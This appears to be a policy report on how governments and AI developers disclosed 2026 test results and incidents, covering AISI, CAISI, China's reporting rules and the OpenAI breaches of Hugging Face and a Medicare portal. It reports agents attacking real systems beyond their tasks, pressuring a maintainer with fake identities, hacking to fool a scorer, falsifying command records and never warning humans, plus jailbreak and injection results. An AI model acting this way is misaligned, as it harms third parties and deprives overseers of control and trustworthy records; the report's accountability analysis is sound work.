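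AISI itself describes the limits of these results. The simulated network had no defenders, lacked many ordinary security tools, and imposed no penalty on a model that set off an alarm, so the test could overstate what the model would achieve against a well-run company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which somebody had already given it access. The test could also understate what the model could do with more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), because each attempt was limited to 100 million and performance was still improving at that limit.

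AISI then built a harder test, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, states that AISI again disabled the cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The cost matters because an attack that needs a few hundred dollars and no expert is open to far more people than one that needs a skilled team.

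Three conditions made the task easier than the headline suggests. Nobody was watching the network, AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI published all of this. Without the router mistake, the models might have needed longer or failed, and finding out which would require another test.

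The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, published a companion post to the report. It told organisations to take services off the open internet where they could, fix vulnerabilities within hours and prepare to isolate compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital's security manager, for example, can follow this advice without knowing the methods the models used. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, admitted that none of the advice was new and warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

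### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026, AISI had to report on its own conduct as well as a model's. It was running seven models in 122 runs to compare an old simulated network with a new one, and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people or organisations online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

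| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, about a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and one bad run may have led to others, so the percentages can't be taken as the models' normal rates of misbehaviour.

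AISI's choices contributed too. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside targets alone. But some agents broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour. AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

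The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It notified GitHub, where most of this happened, before telling the public, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. It then published a summary and a technical report, which the legal news service Out-Law describes as 35 pages long. The press had reported the incident by 4 August, one week after the alert. This is quick for an organisation that has just discovered a serious failure of its own, and less than half the 15 days California allows developers for their reports to the state.

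AISI was unusually frank about the causes. It wrote that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also admitted that it had caught the agents through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the test as it ran. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

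The episode shows that even trusted recipients can lose control of a model, just as a developer can. Governments and outside evaluators receive models in their most dangerous form, with safeguards removed. A country that asks developers to hand over such models ought to publish, at least in outline, how it contains them, and say who checks the containment.

### The same behaviour in a full simulation

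AISI used what it had learned from the summer's incidents to test the next model, GPT-6 Astra, more safely. Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet and the people on it, so that the tested model could not affect anyone real. AISI ran the tests before the public release, again without the cyber classifiers. It published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, after the release.

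A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs although the task did not call for it, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, the attacks became less frequent but still happened occasionally.

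The comparison is complicated by the fact that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who replied "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the test partly measures what happens when no human is available. That condition is realistic for agents that work overnight, but much less so for a supervised assistant.

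The main weakness, which AISI acknowledges, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. It could then have behaved worse than usual because nothing was at stake, or better because it suspected a test. The July incident shows that a model can do similar things on the real internet, though AISI observed this mainly in another company's model. The results support AISI's cautious conclusion that GPT-6 Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation, but they don't show that it would do so in 29.2% of real tasks.

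OpenAI decided to release the model before the public could read AISI's finding. If AISI gave OpenAI the results before the release, the company could take them into account, and a short delay in publication would have done little damage. AISI could make this clear by stating in each report when the developer received the findings.

### Can a company veto or delay a report?

AISI depends on companies that can withdraw their cooperation, so it matters whether they have a say in what it publishes. Neither the Mythos Preview report nor the incident report states whether Anthropic saw a draft, could ask for changes or could delay publication.

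The record suggests that no company has a general veto, or at least that none has used one to stop the most embarrassing findings. AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the July incident and published an unfavourable comparison of OpenAI's newest model with its older ones. One of the companies was still investigating when it responded publicly to the incident in August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so AISI evidently had not waited for that company's investigation to finish.

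This evidence is incomplete because outsiders see only the reports that AISI published. A company might have persuaded AISI to drop a paragraph or hold a result until after a launch, and outsiders would not know. Some requests would be legitimate, such as asking it to correct a factual error or to allow time to repair a safeguard, but none of these requires giving the company control over the conclusions.

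Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because an institute that expects to need early access to the next model has a reason to phrase its criticism gently. For this sort of reason, Kolt and colleagues wanted a government recipient to have legal authority. If AISI had a legal right to test models, it could keep its access even if it lost a company's goodwill. Until it has that right, it could publish the standard terms of its agreements and end each report with a statement of who had reviewed it and what they had asked to remove. METR's joint assessment with four developers already opens with a similar statement.

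### Who holds the institute to account

In Britain, ministers answer to Parliament for their departments' work, so the technology secretary answers for AISI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can call the minister and the institute's staff to give evidence, and can publish its criticism. The National Audit Office can examine whether the department spends its money well. These bodies are forums in Bovens's sense, and the consequences are real, though mostly political.

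The committee has already tried to use this position. In *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), it responded to reports that developers were withholding their models by urging the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Naming them would have been an easy and effective sanction under a voluntary system. The committee's difficulty was having to rely on press reports for information the institute could have given it.

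Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reads secret material and oversees the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, of which the NCSC is a part. AISI belongs to an ordinary department and falls outside that committee's usual remit, even though some of AISI's findings are too sensitive for the technology committee to discuss in public. A sensible arrangement would let a few members of either committee read the unpublished test reports and tell Parliament whether the public summaries are fair.

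No statute established the institute or requires it to publish anything. Its openness in 2026 is a choice by its leaders and ministers, and a later government could reverse it without a vote.

### The United States: more about rivals than about its own companies

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It also tests models under voluntary agreements, and signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

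Those agreements led to public reports at first. The American and British institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, having tested both models before release. Since the American institute was renamed CAISI, its most prominent reports on individual models have been about Chinese models.

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also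 measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives that it considered false or misleading.

This information is valuable to a company choosing a model, and is far more than most developers publish about their own weaknesses. But CAISI released it with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promoting American AI. His department oversees CAISI and is also responsible for helping American industry sell abroad, which gives CAISI a reason to choose tests on which American models do well. The measurements could still be accurate, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

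CAISI's findings on American models reach the public differently. In July 2025 its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. They found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with another kind of attack to take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI described this in a September 2025 post, which fairly presents the episode as a success for voluntary cooperation. But that account came from the company whose product had failed, while CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek under its own name.

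The difference arises partly because CAISI can download an open model and test it without permission, so it has no confidential information to protect and no access to lose. It has both concerns when it works under an agreement with an American company. Government policy adds to the difference. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's strategy, instructs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions "as appropriate". It also tells CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems generally for national security risks, but does not mention publishing those evaluations.

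The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 follows the same pattern. In its summary, AISI says the model trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI's list shows no joint publication about an American model since the o1 report. An American company deciding how to protect itself more urgently needs to know what the strongest models can do, and the best public information on that comes from the British government.

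### The White House Accord and the federal bills

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

A company could put all three in place without publishing anything. An auditor could report to the board, the board committee could meet in private, and the public would learn only that both existed. The Accord is also voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that ignored it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's disapproval. The external auditor is its most promising element, though the open questions about Illinois's audits apply here too.

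In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and hand over information on request. Those that did not comply could not release their models and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for risks including loss of control and use by hostile actors.

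The bill would give the United States a government tester with a legal right to the model, which Britain lacks. How much the public would gain is less clear, because the bill is mainly meant to inform the department and Congress. It had not become law when the companies signed the Accord. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the current session, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

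### China: fast reports to the authorities

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and has written more rules on AI than most countries. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* came out in September 2025. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The framework sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. It deals with loss of control more directly than the first version, and proposes grading risks by a system's capability, where people use it and on what scale.

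The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties of its own. It recommends that developers be open about how their systems work and about their risks, and that the authorities set up ways to share information about threats and incidents. A Chinese developer that published nothing about its tests for biological or cyber misuse would not break any rule in the framework. In this respect it resembles the Seoul commitments, except that no company has promised to follow it.

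China's incident-reporting rules are binding and require very fast reporting. The CAC's *Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to organisations that run networks in China or provide services through them.

| Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central Party and government bodies | 2 hours |
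| Other network operators | 4 hours |

These limits apply to incidents above a certain severity, for example a leak of personal data on a million people or a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The organisation must send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The Chinese threshold would cover far more events than California's, which is $1 billion in damage.

But the rules cover damage to networks and data, whatever the cause, and have no provisions specific to frontier models. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company and stole enough data, the company would have to report it as it would any other break-in. If the agent tried and failed, or deceived its developer without damaging a network, the rules would probably not apply. They serve to get emergency information to officials, and they do not require the CAC to publish the reports or a count of them.

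China mainly publishes its register of generative AI services. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The CAC publishes lists of the registered services, which numbered 346 by the end of March 2025. The lists show that a service passed, but not which tests it took, how it scored or what its developer had to change. The assessment also gives much attention to politically unacceptable content, so a pass reveals little about the risks of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

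Official Chinese reports on how a named frontier model performed in tests for severe misuse or loss of control are hard to find, and none has been as prominent as the British or American ones. The authorities may well have such results. It is odd that foreign readers have to turn to Britain and the United States for a government's view of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Publishing on models and publishing on readiness

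Apart from AISI's incident report, everything described so far is about models or what companies must do. None of it covers how well a government could respond if someone used a model to attack a hospital network, or if an agent were spreading through other people's systems and its developer could not stop it. On the wider reading of "relevant actors", the Declaration also asks governments to be open about their plans for responding to such incidents.

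Published plans mostly treat AI as part of broader planning for national risks and cyber incidents. In 2023, Britain's National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and did not include it among the emergencies for which it describes a scenario and a response. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. The *AI Action Plan* called for updating the government's general playbooks for cyber incidents to account for AI. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks.

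These documents are more useful for handling misuse than loss of control. Agencies that deal with cyberattacks already know whom to call and how to isolate a network, and that knowledge still applies when the attacker uses AI. If a developer could not stop its own AI agent, officials would need to know which company's model it was, whether the company could cut off its computing power, who could order this if the company refused, and what to do if the model was running on stolen servers abroad. California's proposed shutdown order would establish who could order the cutoff in that state.

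Governments have good reasons to keep parts of such plans secret. An attacker who knew which servers officials would disconnect first could avoid them, and the names of the people on duty should stay private. But these reasons don't apply to who is in charge, what legal powers they have, how quickly a developer must inform them, or when they last practised the plan. Publishing this information would also expose missing powers while there was still time to create them.

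AISI's account of its July incident is the closest any of the three governments has come to publishing evidence of its readiness. It shows how long an official body took to notice and then stop a model acting outside its limits, and why it hadn't noticed sooner. This was an easy case because the agents were running on AISI's own machines and its staff could switch them off. An exercise in which the model runs on a company's servers, or on someone else's, would be a harder test. The government could publish the response times and lessons while keeping the scenario secret.

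## The AI agent breaches of 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without permission. The victims of each breach could act on the news if they heard it in time. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has the fullest public record. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal, and the government heard about it nearly three months later.

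### Hugging Face: nine days from attack to attribution

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI, the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described what the intruder had reached and said it was still checking whether the breach affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review their recent account activity, and said it had informed law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used,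 and suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open one.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, which the company did not yet connect with the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. The two companies identified the attacker by privately combining the evidence each held.

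OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that this was five days after Hugging Face's notice. But OpenAI had made the connection only on 20 July.

OpenAI was quick if the count starts on 20 July, but its record looks worse if the count starts earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or did not act on.

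OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the significance of the agents' messages. One team therefore knew something that the people able to act on it did not. This makes it hard to say when OpenAI as a company discovered the problem, and most reporting deadlines run from the date of discovery.

### How OpenAI's first account changed

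In its 21 July announcement, the company attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. The correction mattered because customers could easily have taken "pre-release" to mean a product about to reach them.

The same update named the third-party software in which the agents had found a previously unknown flaw. The first announcement, a week earlier, had mentioned the flaw but not the product. The delay gave the software's maker some time to work on a fix, and readers lost very little. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly.

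Meanwhile, executives at AI companies were calling for a fuller account. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was ongoing. The technical report came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack.

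Revisions like these do not show that the first announcement came too early. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the real failure would be to change a claim silently, since a dated correction records what the company knew at each point. OpenAI dated its updates and left the original text below them, so readers can compare the two.

### What METR and Redwood could see

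OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), were published on the same day as OpenAI's.

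| | Available to the investigators | Unavailable or outside their remit |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up | Direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI had locked away |
| People | Nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own report before publication |
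| Period | 26 June to 13 July | The first signs in May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions, mostly about how the agents behaved and reasoned | OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes |

The right-hand column leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. The investigators could establish what the agents did in July, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The public has only OpenAI's own account of those two questions.

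OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work. It gave intellectual property as its reason. For example, it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Their report opened with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR's earlier joint assessment of four developers had opened with a similar statement.

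The investigators acknowledged limits to their independence. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

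Another weakness is that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked samples by hand, but any later investigation of this size will face the same problem, whatever terms OpenAI sets.

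### What the investigators added, and what stayed unpublished

OpenAI did not say in July how many agents were involved. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They attributed roughly 95% of the agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July explanation of the attack, which was that its models broke in to get the solutions to the test. Many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. OpenAI agreed in its August account that most of the agents already had the right answer.

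The second correction matters more for judging the risk. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and may not have regarded its work as cheating. The transcripts contradict this, because the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. The investigators searched the transcripts for any agent that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

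At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records that showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the cases found were small trials, but the falsification still matters for any report that relies on a developer's logs, including one to a regulator, because the agents had begun to tamper with the evidence.

Several things remained unpublished after 26 August:

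- **The transcripts and the full message board.** Outsiders have to rely on the two reports' selection.
- **Details of the research model.** The investigators note that OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the model.
- **The name of one affected company.** OpenAI calls it "Organization 1", although it names two other companies whose products or services were involved. The agents had used an account there to store stolen credentials.
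- **Why the warning in May went no further.** OpenAI says that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

The company's name is the easiest of these omissions to defend, since OpenAI found no damage to that company beyond the use of one customer's account. The last item is harder to defend because it concerns OpenAI's own management and would not help an attacker. It was also outside the investigators' remit.

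### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found the breach while searching its old test and training records after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government later released.

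OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, about 83 days after the breach. The dates usually given are 84 days apart, but the first is in American time and the second in Australian time. OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach for roughly the first 55 days, but for at least the last 29 it knew and did not tell Services Australia. In the middle of those four weeks, it published its long report on the Hugging Face attack.

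The notice was an email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 am, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The email gave the main facts. OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way into the server and read internal files, that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and that it was willing to provide a briefing. But an email to that inbox about a "security vulnerability" looks like routine work for a technical team. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not know until nine days after the email.

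The government therefore caused some of the delay itself. It then had to decide when to tell the public, and in the released messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, but had since concluded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

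Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The main difference from the Hugging Face case is that Hugging Face had its own alarm and could warn its users without waiting for OpenAI. Services Australia had no such alarm, so the whole timetable depended on OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

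### Four disclosures compared

The table sets these two cases beside Anthropic's and Google's. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victims or authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connected with the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
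| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, by the Prime Minister |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April, exact dates unknown | Late July, exact date unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google: a test in May | May, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |

Anthropic found its three breaches only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own records. If the search began after 21 July, Anthropic published within nine days of finding the breaches, but the earliest may have been three months old by then.

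Google confirmed its case only after journalists had reported it, about four months after the test. It is unclear whether Google would otherwise have told the public.

Hugging Face, which did not develop the model, informed the public sooner after the event than any of the three developers did. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company under attack can see the damage, while a developer may have to search an enormous archive for it. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that its review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The dates of almost all those notices are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 29 days in the Medicare case were typical.

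### Was a report due in California or New York?

California's SB 53 defines the incidents that developers must report much more narrowly than press coverage in 2025 suggested, and this attack could meet only the part of the definition on deception. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs), for example, listed autonomous cyberattacks among the reportable incidents, so readers could easily have expected the state to hear about an attack like this.

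That requires a model to have deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsified records are the best evidence that this happened. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception should not apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, as their written reasoning indicates, and that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. It could add that the trials were too small to increase the risk materially.

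The reply about the scorer is weaker than it looks, because people who monitor agents also rely on an accurate record of what the agents did. OpenAI called the whole incident a "warning shot", which makes it awkward to argue that it revealed no material increase in risk. So a report was arguably due, though a court could reasonably disagree.

The deadline is just as uncertain. Fifteen days from 20 July was 4 August, but the investigators learned of the falsified records only on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August. If OpenAI did not know about them earlier, it could argue that it discovered the reportable part of the incident in mid-August and had until the end of the month to report it. Both companies' customers had known the main facts since July.

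New York's law was not yet in force, so no report was due there. If its 72-hour limit had run from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. If it had run from 5 July, when the company opened its first security incident, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A state agency that received a short report that day could at least have asked why the tests had resumed. But the shorter limit helps only if the law's definition of a reportable incident includes one that has not yet hurt anyone outside the company, and California's definition probably does not.

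The Medicare breach was even less likely to be reportable in California, since there was no injury, no great damage and no known deception.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent California an incident report about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chronology mentions no such report, but it covers technical events and ends on 20 July, so the omission is weak evidence that none was sent. The claims in the state's later lawsuit, as described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, do not depend on whether OpenAI filed a report. The state could disclose whether it received one without revealing its contents.

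A CNA explainer published in September found no general duty in the United States to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Federal rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was privately held in July. State data breach laws apply when certain kinds of personal information are exposed.

### The inquiries and lawsuits that followed

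The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the attack gives the FTC more to examine. The commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach.

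The legislators behind the first state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, responded on 4 September by asking developers for a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They explained that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

California's lawsuit of 16 November goes furthest in trying to hold OpenAI accountable for what it told the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its agents under strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that they were escaping.

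OpenAI itself had described many of those signs in August. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing less. Kolt and colleagues had proposed protecting companies from liability for what they report, partly to avoid discouraging disclosure. But complete protection would go too far here, because it would also cover the conduct that the report describes. A narrower rule could stop a state from using a promptly filed report as proof of fault, while still letting it prove the same facts from other records.

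The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches may lead to formal proceedings. The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review of its own systems. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The government is considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The breach has also strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

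The Australian hearing has produced the clearest public accountability so far. Legislators publicly questioned a senior executive, who gave a reason for the delay and accepted that it was inadequate. The inquiry could not fine OpenAI, but the public has learned more about who knew what, and when, from the inquiry and the released documents than from the company's own statements about the breach.

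### Early notice, or investigation first?

OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Medicare case is worth taking seriously. If a company warns a government of a possible breach in its health system and then finds that the agent read only harmless files, it will have caused needless alarm. Early accounts are also often wrong. A developer searching billions of test runs will find many suspicious traces, and if it sends a warning about each one, recipients may stop reading the warnings.

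The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much extra time can improve an account. By the end of the first visit, the investigators had only about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen, and they had received the full message board late on the last day. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. A later check showed that those transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied enough transcripts to raise coverage to over 90%, and the investigators learned only then that agents had falsified records. Earlier, they had also mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for the name of a phase in the agents' plan.

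If the investigators had published at the beginning of August, they would have missed one of their most important findings, but nothing they learned between then and 26 August was needed to warn Hugging Face. By 20 July, OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had taken, which was what Hugging Face most needed to know. Services Australia likewise needed to know which server the agent had entered, when, and how. It could then have searched its own records, which a developer in another country cannot do. An early warning therefore also improves the investigation, as it did when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence.

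In July, OpenAI correctly announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but its explanation of their motive was wrong and shaped press coverage for weeks. In a first notice, a company can leave out motives, list what it has confirmed, and say what it is still checking. Hugging Face did roughly this on 16 July, when it gave its users practical advice while admitting that it did not know whose model had attacked it.

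By the same reasoning, a developer can take longer to tell the public than to tell the victim. A delay of several days would have been reasonable so that Services Australia could fix its portal before anyone announced the weakness. The public explanation can take longer still. METR has argued, as The Decoder reports, that a full investigation may take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can supply the basic facts sooner. On this view, the 37 days OpenAI took to publish a technical report seem acceptable, since it had told Hugging Face at once and published updates along the way, but its 29 days of silence towards Services Australia do not.

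False alarms still do harm, but a developer can limit it by stating how confident it is and by sending urgent notices only when an agent actually got into somebody's system. A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to go through the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear at once. Governments could make this easier by publishing a contact who answers at night, because even a notice sent on 12 August would have done little good while it sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs.
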